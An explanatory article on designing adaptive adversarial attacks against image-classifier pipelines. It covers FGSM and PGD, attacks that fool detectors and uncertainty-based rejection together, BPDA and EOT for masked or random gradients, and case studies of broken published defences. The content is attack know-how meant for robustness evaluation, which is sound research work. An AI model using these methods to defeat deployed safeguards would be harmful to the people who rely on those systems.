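# Designing adversarial attacks around a model's pipeline, including joint attacks on accuracy and uncertainty

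## Adversarial examples, model pipelines and uncertainty estimates

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a search for an input that makes the model fail. The best-known kind starts from an input the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph, and changes it so slightly that a person would still see the same thing, but the model returns a wrong label. Researchers use these attacks to measure how robust a model is.

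The model under attack is often one part of a pipeline, the full chain of steps from input to final output. A deployed pipeline may resize or clean its input, run several neural networks, average their outputs, estimate how uncertain the result is, and decline to answer when that estimate is too high. An attack aimed at a single network can fail because of another step in the pipeline. Such a failure is weak evidence of robustness, since an attack that accounts for that step may succeed. Evaluators therefore distinguish an oblivious attack, which does not account for the defence in place, from an adaptive attack, which they design with full knowledge of how the defence works.

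### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a natural one but that the model misclassifies. At first it was unclear why such inputs exist. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains them starting from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker shifts every input value by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The sum then grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. For an image of 784 pixels with m = 0.1, shifting each pixel by ε = 0.1 raises the sum by almost 8. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because its effects mostly cancel. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for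 the same thing to happen to them.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers measure this change in several ways, including the number of pixels changed (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2), and the largest change to any one pixel (L∞). Most of the formulas below use L∞. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) lists the common L∞ budgets for pixel values between 0 and 1 as 0.3 for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images of ten kinds of object. The CIFAR-10 budget allows each colour value, which has 256 possible levels, to move by at most eight. Researchers settled on these conventions largely because standard models fail completely at those sizes. A result at one budget does not carry over to a larger one.

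An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must output the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand.

### Two gradient attacks

Both standard attacks use a loss function L(θ, x, y), where θ denotes the model's parameters, x the input and y the correct label. The loss is large when the model does badly. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small. An attacker keeps θ fixed and looks for a perturbation δ, no larger than the budget, that maximizes L(θ, x + δ, y).

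The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss, producing x′. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. After training on such examples, the same kind of network had an error rate of 17.9% against the attack, but its average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. A single network's stated confidence was therefore a poor indicator of error from the start, which is one reason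 people turned to richer estimates of uncertainty.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The input after t steps is xₜ, and α is the step size, usually well below ε. After each step, the projection Π moves any point that has left the region within ε of the original input back to the nearest point inside. Since the attacker wants the loss to rise, this is gradient ascent on the loss, or descent on its negative. The attack recomputes the gradient at each new point because a network is only roughly linear, and a direction that works well at x may work poorly a short distance away.

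Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for PGD as the standard test. For each of several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and recorded the loss at which each run levelled off. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence comes from ordinary classifiers and the cross-entropy loss, so the conjecture may not hold for a pipeline with random steps or for an attacker who wants something other than a wrong label.

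Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation the budget allows. Nobody can try every perturbation, so testing with actual attacks gives only an upper estimate, which depends on the attacks used. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained to withstand PGD kept more than 64% accuracy against attacks built without access to it, and 46% against the strongest attacks that used its own gradients.

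### What the attacker knows

The gap between those two figures comes from how much the attacker knows. In the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but NIST explains that they are made to test a system against the worst case.

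The new edition of the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), is a draft open for public comment until 18 December 2026. According to NIST's (2026) announcement, it concentrates on agentic systems, meaning models that take actions with tools. It also uses "SI systems", for Super Intelligence, where the 2025 edition had "AI systems". The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. In this scheme, the attacks described so far belong to the deployment stage, after training has finished. The attacker controls the test input and aims to make the system produce outputs that suit the attacker, which the 2025 edition calls an integrity violation. That edition calls the whole class evasion attacks.

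For pipelines with a defence, the white-box label leaves something out. An attacker may hold every parameter of the classifier and have no idea that a second component is checking its inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, drew the lines with this in mind. They studied detectors, components that try to recognise adversarial examples and reject them, and they defined three levels of attacker:

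- A zero-knowledge attacker builds adversarial examples against the unprotected classifier and does not know that a detector exists. This is the oblivious attack.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows which detection scheme is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and all its parameters, and can try to evade classifier and detector together. This is the adaptive white-box attack.

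Each level has its own test. The evaluator begins with a strong oblivious attack, and a detector that misses it will fail the other tests too. Next comes the perfect-knowledge attack. The evaluator has to write a new loss function that also covers the detector, which Carlini and Wagner call the most difficult step. The limited-knowledge test is informative only if the detector stopped the oblivious attack but not the perfect-knowledge attack. For this test, the evaluator trains a substitute model on separate data, attacks it, and checks whether the resulting examples also fool the original. They often do, a property called transferability.

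One of the ten detection schemes in Carlini and Wagner's study shows how much a detector's measured performance can depend on what the attacker knows. The scheme trains a network with an extra class for adversarial examples. Against the oblivious attack on MNIST, it caught 98.5% of them. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image, measured in L2 distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

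### From input to answer

Consider a photograph on its way through a full pipeline. Preprocessing comes first: the system resizes and crops the image and rescales its pixel values, and some defences also blur it or add random noise at this point. A neural network then turns the image into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

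pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every pᵢ is positive, and they add up to 1. A plain classifier would stop here and return the class with the highest probability.

Many pipelines instead collect several sets of probabilities for the same image and average them. The theoretical model for this is the Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights in place of one fixed set. Training starts from a prior distribution and updates it with the data D to a posterior, p(w | D), under which weights that explain the data well are more probable. The prediction is an average over all possible weights w:

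p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

No one can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network, so the system samples a limited number of weight settings and averages their outputs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampling method researchers treat as the gold standard, works only for models of up to a few hundred thousand parameters. Larger networks need approximations that take less computation.

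Monte Carlo dropout estimates a network's uncertainty with less computation than most other methods. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that dropout training can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. To estimate uncertainty, an engineer keeps dropout active after training and runs the same input through the network many times. Each run uses a different random subset of units, so the answers vary slightly.

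A deep ensemble trains several networks separately, each from its own random starting weights, and averages their predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016) proposed this as a non-Bayesian alternative in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Others, including Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, class it as another approximation to the Bayesian average. The classification matters little to an attacker, but it does matter that an ensemble's members stay fixed between queries, whereas dropout samples a new network on every pass.

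From the collected outputs the pipeline computes an uncertainty estimate, s(x), and compares it with a threshold τ. If s(x) ≤ τ, the system returns its label. Otherwise it rejects the input, perhaps passing it to a person. This arrangement is selective prediction. A low threshold rejects more mistakes along with more good answers, so evaluators usually report accuracy over a range of thresholds. (Some pipelines express doubt differently and return a prediction set, a list of labels built to contain the true one with a stated probability.)

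Selective prediction could work as a defence if adversarial examples lie away from the networks' training data. The networks should then disagree about them, which should raise the uncertainty estimate above the threshold at which the system abstains.

### Measuring uncertainty

The commonest estimate is entropy, H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. Applied to the average of M networks, entropy measures total uncertainty, and it splits into two parts. With pₘ for the output of network m and p̄ for the average output, the ensemble version in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of the field, amounts to this:

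H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. It represents data (or "aleatoric") uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the data, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, and it represents model (or "epistemic") uncertainty. It is large when the networks are individually confident but make different predictions. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2017) explains that collecting more data can reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

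A small calculation illustrates the split. Two networks, A and B, each give a probability that a picture shows a cat rather than a dog, the only other class. Entropies use natural logarithms, and the last column gives the variance of the two cat probabilities.

| A | B | Average | Total uncertainty | Data part | Model part | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
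| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

Total uncertainty is the same when both networks are undecided as when they disagree, and only the split distinguishes these cases. The variance across networks follows the model part here, and Smith and Gal (2018) explain why in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. They expanded the mutual information as a series and found that its leading term is the variance, averaged over the classes, times a constant. Many systems use the variance for this reason, or because it is easy to compute.

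Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found incoherencies in both measures and questioned whether total uncertainty should be split into a sum of aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that the two kinds often do not separate cleanly, but uses mutual information because it is widespread and has worked in practice. The dispute affects how the numbers should be interpreted, but an attacker is mainly concerned with which number the pipeline compares with its threshold. If that number is the mutual information or the variance, the networks only have to agree, so two networks that both give the wrong label a probability of 0.51 will pass. A threshold on total entropy also requires the networks to be confident.

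### Fitting the attack to the pipeline

In 2024, after re-examining published claims that Bayesian neural networks inherently resist adversarial attacks, Feng and Rudner's group recommended that evaluators design "attacks appropriate for the model pipeline." They suggest working out from the model's design how it might break, and their example is an attack on both accuracy and the uncertainty estimate.

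Suppose the picture in the table shows a dog, and the pipeline rejects any input with a total uncertainty above 0.3. An attacker who runs PGD on the classification loss alone is searching only for a wrong label. The search may well end near the second row, where one network is fooled and the other is not. The threshold would then reject the input, and the defence would appear to work. But another image within the same budget may put both networks at 0.99 for cat, as in the third row, and the pipeline would accept it. A joint attack searches directly for such an image by seeking both a wrong prediction and a low uncertainty estimate on the same input.

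Ledda and colleagues describe attacks that target only a model's uncertainty estimate, whether or not its prediction is correct. An overconfidence attack lowers the estimated uncertainty, so that people trust outputs they should check. An underconfidence attack raises it, so a doctor who relies on the system to flag doubtful scans may spend the day rechecking correct diagnoses.

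## Turning a pipeline into an attack objective

A gradient attack needs a number to increase or decrease, and the choice of that number determines what the attack finds. Cross-entropy loss is a reasonable default for a plain classifier. For a longer pipeline, it is safer for the evaluator to first write a condition that defines which final outputs count as failures, then look for a loss that leads to those outputs.

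### When a pipeline with rejection fails

Take a pipeline with selective prediction, which returns its label ŷ(x) only when s(x) ≤ τ. An attack on an input x with correct label y succeeds if it finds an x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, ŷ(x′) ≠ y and s(x′) ≤ τ

all hold together. A wrong label that the pipeline rejects is not a failure under this definition. (Where rejections are themselves costly, the evaluator needs a different condition.)

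Suppose there are three classes, class 1 is correct, and the pipeline rejects any output with an entropy above 0.5 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Here are four possible outputs:

| Output | Label | Entropy | Cross-entropy loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 1 | 0.38 | 0.11 | accepted, correct |
| (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) | 2 | 0.85 | 0.92 | rejected |
| (0.05, 0.94, 0.01) | 2 | 0.25 | 3.00 | accepted, wrong |
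| (0.04, 0.50, 0.46) | 2 | 0.83 | 3.22 | rejected |

The clean image gives the output (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), and the attacker wants something like (0.05, 0.94, 0.01). As with the cat and the dog, a search for any wrong label may end at a rejected output, here (0.40, 0.55, 0.05). Maximizing cross-entropy can also fail, because (0.04, 0.50, 0.46) has a higher loss than the output the attacker wants, but the pipeline rejects it too. More steps would not fix this, since even an attack that drove the probability of class 1 to zero could finish at (0, 0.5, 0.5), where the entropy is 0.69.

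*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls a loss like this inconsistent, because a perfect optimizer could find its best value and the attack could still fail. The paper treats this as a more serious fault than being hard to optimize. Choosing a target class often removes the inconsistency. In the example, any output that gives class 2 a probability of at least 0.87 has an entropy below 0.5, however the remaining probability is split between the other two classes. Maximizing the probability of class 2 therefore satisfies the whole condition if the budget is large enough to reach 0.87. The attacker can repeat this for every wrong class and keep the best result, which is known as a multi-targeted attack. If the budget is too small to reach 0.87, the attacker needs a loss that balances the label against the entropy more carefully.

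### Putting the parts into one function

The easiest adaptation is to attack the preprocessing and the network together. One of the ten schemes that Carlini and Wagner broke blurs every image before classifying it, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block around it. The blur undoes about 80% of ordinary attacks that only just cross into the wrong class, so it looks useful when tested only against attacks that don't account for it.

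Blurring an image with a 3×3 average is a convolution whose nine weights all equal 1/9, and image networks consist mostly of convolutions. Carlini and Wagner therefore treated the blur as one more layer and attacked F′(x) = F(blur(x)) instead of F(x). If B is the matrix that performs the blur and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the blurred image, the gradient with respect to the original image is Bᵀg, which standard software computes automatically. The adapted attack needed no larger change to the image than an attack on the unprotected network.

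Tramèr's group later did the same to a defence that compresses images by keeping only their strongest frequency components. Its designers had tested it by making adversarial examples for the undefended network and then compressing them. When the attack included the compression, it altered a median of 14.8 pixels on MNIST, against about 15 for a network with no defence. When a preprocessing step is random or has no useful gradient, the attacker has to approximate the gradient.

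A detector can go into the same function. Suppose the classifier has N logits Zᵢ(x), and a separate detector produces a score D(x) that is positive when it flags the input. Carlini and Wagner defined a combined classifier G with N + 1 classes. Its first N logits are those of the original classifier, and the last one is

(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x)

As long as the largest original logit is positive, this extra logit exceeds all the others exactly when the detector flags the input. The extra class represents rejection, so an ordinary targeted attack on G searches for an input that is both misclassified and accepted. On MNIST, the attack succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for attacking the classifier alone.

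The attack uses a single constant to weigh the loss against the size of the change, and no constant works well if the loss varies over several orders of magnitude. The product is meant to keep G mostly linear so that the loss doesn't vary this much.

### How thirteen published defences fell

Earlier papers that broke defences usually showed only the final attack. Tramèr and colleagues set out to show how they arrived at theirs, dead ends included. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), each to illustrate a different idea, and followed much the same procedure for all of them:

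1. Read the paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable, and look for odd numbers in its own evaluation.
2. Read the code, which may differ from the paper's description or contain steps the paper leaves out.
3. Guess which component carries the apparent robustness, and test the guess with a small experiment.
4. Write the simplest loss whose best value means a successful attack, choose a method to optimize it, and go back to the guess if it fails.

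They add complexity only when a simpler attack has failed, because a simple attack is easier to debug. If an attack with a four-term loss fails, there are many possible explanations.

The table lists the defences by name. Figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 unless it says otherwise, with the earlier result first.

| Defence | Main idea | What the attack did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which ruins gradients | Averaged gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the input | 50.0% → 0.16% |
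| The Odds are Odd | Rejects inputs whose logits shift under noise | Matched the logits of a clean image from another class | Detection rate 71.4% → 0% |
| Generative classifiers | Scores each class with several networks and four terms | Found the one term that mattered, then matched another image's features | Down to 1% |
| Robust sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image | Attacked through the compression | No harder to fool than an undefended network |
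| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | Gives each class a fixed point in feature space | Aimed at those points directly | 24% → under 0.5% |
| Error correcting codes | Combines networks that answer different yes-or-no questions | Removed numerically unstable steps | 57% → under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains networks to differ in their wrong answers | Took larger and more numerous steps, then added a different attack | 48% → 0% |
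| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | Ran PGD on their average | 13.5% → 1.5%, with a smaller budget |
| Temporal dependency | Checks a transcript of part of a recording against the whole | Fixed the target for the partial transcript | Fooled every time |
| Mixup inference | Averages over blends with random images | Averaged gradients over the blends | 57% → 43.9% |
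| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | Averaged gradients over the random choices | 35% → 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Adds one detector per class | Attacked each wrong class together with its own detector | 30% → 11% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Rejects inputs that are unstable under noise or unusually hard to attack | Searched between the clean image and a confident adversarial one | 0%, with none detected |

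The designers of most of these defences had already run some adaptive test, but they often reused an attack written for an earlier defence. Breaking ensemble diversity did not require a new loss. Its designers had run PGD for ten small steps, and tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% when the attack was also repeated three times. An attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the clean one fooled the model on the remaining images.

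The results varied, though. Mixup inference fell only to about the accuracy of its underlying network, which was adversarially trained and scored 42.5%. ME-Net seems to have gained some robustness, since Tramèr's group could not push its network's accuracy below 10% even with the preprocessing removed. But ME-Net combined with adversarial training scored 32%, while adversarial training alone scored more than 40%, probably because the attack ME-Net's designers used during training was too weak to find the worst examples.

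The group also did not always follow its own rule about consistent losses. EMPIR returns the majority vote of three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two. The group's loss averaged the three networks' probabilities, which ignores the majority vote, but it was the simplest loss available and already reduced accuracy to 1.5%. Researchers behind twelve of the thirteen defences replied to the group and confirmed the results.

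### Two of the attacks, step by step

*Rethinking softmax cross-entropy* trains a network g to output a vector of features instead of class scores. Each class i has a fixed point μᵢ in the feature space, and the classifier returns the class whose point is nearest to g(x). Standard attacks require logits, so the attack's designers defined them as zᵢ = −‖g(x) − μᵢ‖, applied softmax, and used the cross-entropy loss as the attack objective.

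Tramèr and colleagues first looked at these logits and found that the largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit equals the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. With a gap of 200, the wrong classes have probabilities of around e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. In this case of gradient masking, the attack has no direction to follow even though adversarial examples may be close by.

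An older defence had produced similar logits, and dividing them by a large constant was enough to break it. Here the same trick lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, but even that small drop suggested a problem with the gradients. Dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change the predicted class, so it should have done little to help an attack whose gradients were already working well.

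The group then went back to the rule the classifier actually uses, which involves no softmax at all. For each wrong class i they minimized

L(x′) = ‖g(x′) − μᵢ‖²

The objective reaches its minimum of zero when the features are at the point for class i, where the classifier must return i. Its gradient is also large when the features are far from that point, which is when a large gradient is most useful. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031, roughly the usual 8/255.

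*Error correcting codes* combines M networks. Each class has a codeword of M zeros and ones, and network m learns to output the m-th digit of the codeword for the image's class. The pipeline returns the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' outputs. If the codewords differ in many places, fooling one or two networks doesn't change the predicted class.

What made the group suspicious was a number in the original evaluation: nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess, which on ten equally common classes means 10%. The attack in the original evaluation must have been failing for some other reason. (The designers had read the same curve the opposite way, as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy did fall as the budget grew.)

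The reason was in the code, which passed each network's output through a sigmoid function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, then through a logarithm, a softmax, and a second logarithm inside the cross-entropy loss. This sequence is numerically very unstable. Tramèr's group removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, which depends on the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score.

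That brought accuracy below 20% at ε = 0.031. The group then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, started five times from different random points, and kept any adversarial example found along the way, even if later steps lost it. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the 57% the designers had reported.

A loss can have good gradients and still not represent what the attack must achieve, as happened with *Asymmetrical adversarial training*. One version of this defence has an ordinary classifier and a detector hᵢ for every class i. It rejects an input if the detector for the predicted class gives a low score. The designers' own attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. But if the classifier predicts "ship" and the highest score comes from the "truck" detector, raising that score doesn't help get the input accepted.

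Tramèr and colleagues solved this by choosing a fixed target class t. The attack raises the classifier's logit for t until it exceeds all the others by a small margin, then raises only hₜ. It doesn't try to make the classifier more confident, since the pipeline never checks that. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean inputs, the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 30% to 11%.

### Dummy classes and the DAWA attack

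Tramèr's group warned against treating these attacks as templates, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. The same applies to packaged attacks such as AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that many researchers run with default settings. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded, while the tailored attacks broke both completely. Dummy-class defences are a more recent example.

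Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give an adversarial example the same label as the original image, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat on clean images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argued that this requirement is too strict. Their method, DUCAT, adds a dummy class for each of the K real classes, so the network has 2K outputs. During training, a clean image of a cat is labeled mostly as "cat", and an adversarially altered one is labeled as "dummy cat". If the deployed network predicts a dummy class, a final step outside the network converts it to the corresponding real class.

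Adding DUCAT to standard adversarial training appeared to improve both accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 88.81%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 58.61%.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed in March 2026 that the second gain came from a mismatch between the attack's goal and the pipeline. Write a for the logit of the correct class, b for the logit of its dummy, and r for the highest logit among all the other classes. A standard attack seeks

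a − max(b, r) < 0

because any class other than the correct one looks like an error. The pipeline, however, returns the correct label whenever either a or b is the largest. It fails only if

max(a, b) − r < 0

With a = 1, b = 4 and r = 0.5, the standard margin is −3, so by that measure the attack clearly succeeds. But the pipeline's margin is 3.5, so the user sees the right answer. Yu's group calls the dummy class a "safe sink".

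Attacks drift into the dummy class because of the derivative of cross-entropy. At least at the last layer, an attack on the correct label raises each other logit in proportion to that class's current probability. It therefore pushes hardest towards the most probable of the other classes, which DUCAT's training tends to make the dummy class for altered images.

DAWA lowers both logits. Let d be the dummy label, z the full set of logits, and CE the cross-entropy loss. The attack maximizes

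L = α · CE(z/q, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z/q, d)

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(a − b)))

The weight α is close to 1 when the correct class is well ahead of its dummy and close to 0 when the dummy is ahead, so the attack focuses on whichever is the greater obstacle. The constant c sets how sharply α switches. The number q is the gap between the two largest logits, and the attack treats both q and α as constants when it computes gradients. Dividing the logits by q makes this gap exactly 1, so the top class's probability is at most 0.73. This prevents the rounding problem that masked the gradients of *Rethinking softmax cross-entropy*.

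An abrupt switch would also match the failure condition, but it works less well. If α is exactly 1, the dummy drops out of the loss, and a step that lowers a will tend to raise b. When a and b are equal, the smooth version sets α to one half, and the step lowers both. In the experiments, the attack on DUCAT with standard adversarial training was strongest at c ≈ 2 and weakened as c grew and the switch became more abrupt.

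Yu and colleagues tested three versions of DUCAT, each built on a different form of adversarial training. The stronger DAWA runs use 1,000 steps and add targeted attacks. The last column gives the accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured for the same training without dummy classes. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | DUCAT, AutoAttack (4,900 steps) | DUCAT, DAWA (100 steps) | DUCAT, DAWA (1,000 steps) | No dummy classes, AutoAttack |
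|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% | 46.74% |
| MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% | 46.70% |
| Consistency | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% | 47.72% |

Against the PGD version, DAWA did more damage in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. DAWA's results are reasonably comparable with the last column, because AutoAttack's goal is the right one for a network without dummy classes. In all three cases, adding dummy classes made the model less robust, though it improved clean accuracy.

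Wang's group had considered an attacker who knows about the dummy classes and has white-box access, which they define as access to the network's architecture, parameters, gradients and training data. They exclude the final step that converts dummy labels back to real ones, because it lies outside the network and a defender could shuffle the pairs, forcing an attacker to work them out through queries. This protection is weak, because anyone who holds the parameters can run an ordinary attack on a few images of each class and note which dummy output activates.

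They also tried targeted attacks, which could in principle avoid the sink, but they chose the targets at random. The PGD version of DUCAT kept about 70% accuracy against these attacks and 65% against the untargeted attack. The same adversarial training without dummy classes kept 73% and 52% respectively, so random targets were a weak test of either model. A multi-targeted attack would have tried every wrong class on each image and kept whichever worked.

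## Computing gradients through random and non-differentiable steps

DAWA needed only a better objective, because DUCAT's network has usable gradients. In other pipelines, an attack can fail even with the right objective. Suppose the preprocessing rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient of any loss with respect to the original image is zero nearly everywhere. PGD then stays where it started, although pushing many pixels just past a rounding threshold might well change the predicted label.

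Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradients are too small, noisy or wrong to guide an attack to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced it to three features of a defence's design. Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others make random choices, so a gradient computed for one set of choices may not work for the next. A few run a long loop of computations, and the gradient vanishes or explodes when backpropagated through it.

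Masking can also arise without any such design, as in *Rethinking softmax cross-entropy*. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that gradients rounded to zero in ordinary networks trained to read voting marks. These networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and the attack became effective again only with a different loss. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking even in fully differentiable models.

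### A smooth stand-in on the backward pass

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through each step of the pipeline and records the results. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of those steps, working from the loss back to the input. Athalye and his co-authors proposed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the troublesome derivative on the backward pass with the derivative of a similar, smooth function.

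The simplest case is a preprocessing step g whose output looks much like its input, so that g(x) ≈ x. The attacker treats the derivative of g as 1, which gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

where f is the network and x̂ the current image. In the rounding example, a pixel of 0.40 becomes 0.43. The attacker computes the network's gradient at 0.43 and uses it to move the original pixel from 0.40. This was enough against defences that reduce the number of colour levels or compress the image as a JPEG.

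When the output of a step doesn't resemble its input, the attacker has to find another stand-in. A defence called thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold k/10, and Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump on the backward pass with the ramp

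min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

which starts to rise at the same point. The designers' own attack had left the encoded network with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 0%, and to 1% at half that budget. A version that also used adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

Keeping the real step on the forward pass lets the attacker compute gradients at values the network will actually receive. When Athalye's group tried the stand-in on both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. Each BPDA gradient is still slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

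An evaluator who can compute both the true gradient and a stand-in should run attacks with both, because either can give the stronger attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image to remove adversarial changes. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks using its true gradients but collapsed under BPDA. For the defences that produced more realistic reconstructions, the true gradients gave the strongest attack or came close to it, except at the large budget of 16/255, where a neural-network stand-in sometimes did better.

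### Averaging over the random choices

For a random pipeline, the attacker can aim at its average behaviour. Let t be a random transformation, such as a resize to a randomly chosen size. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

E stands for the average over all possible transformations, and t₁ to tₖ are k random draws. The attacker makes fresh draws at every step. The attacker needs to know how the pipeline makes its random choices, but not which ones it will make when it processes the adversarial input.

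One defence that Athalye and colleagues attacked switches off units at random while the network runs. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step, but Athalye's group took many steps, averaging ten gradients at each, and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defence resizes and pads each image at random. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye's group drew new patterns throughout the attack and cut accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the network ten times out of ten.

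They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. They judged six of those completely broken, with at most 9% accuracy left when used without adversarial training. The seventh, Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one produced by a generative network, kept 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

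The number of draws needed depends on the pipeline. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* found that plain PGD, with no averaging, worked well against randomly chosen members of an ensemble if they shared an architecture and were trained in the ordinary way, because one adversarial image fooled them all. Plain PGD could fail when the members were more diverse. For defences that apply many random transformations, *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that the gradient was still too noisy after averaging. An attack designed to reduce that noise almost completely defeated a defence that had held up better against plain EOT.

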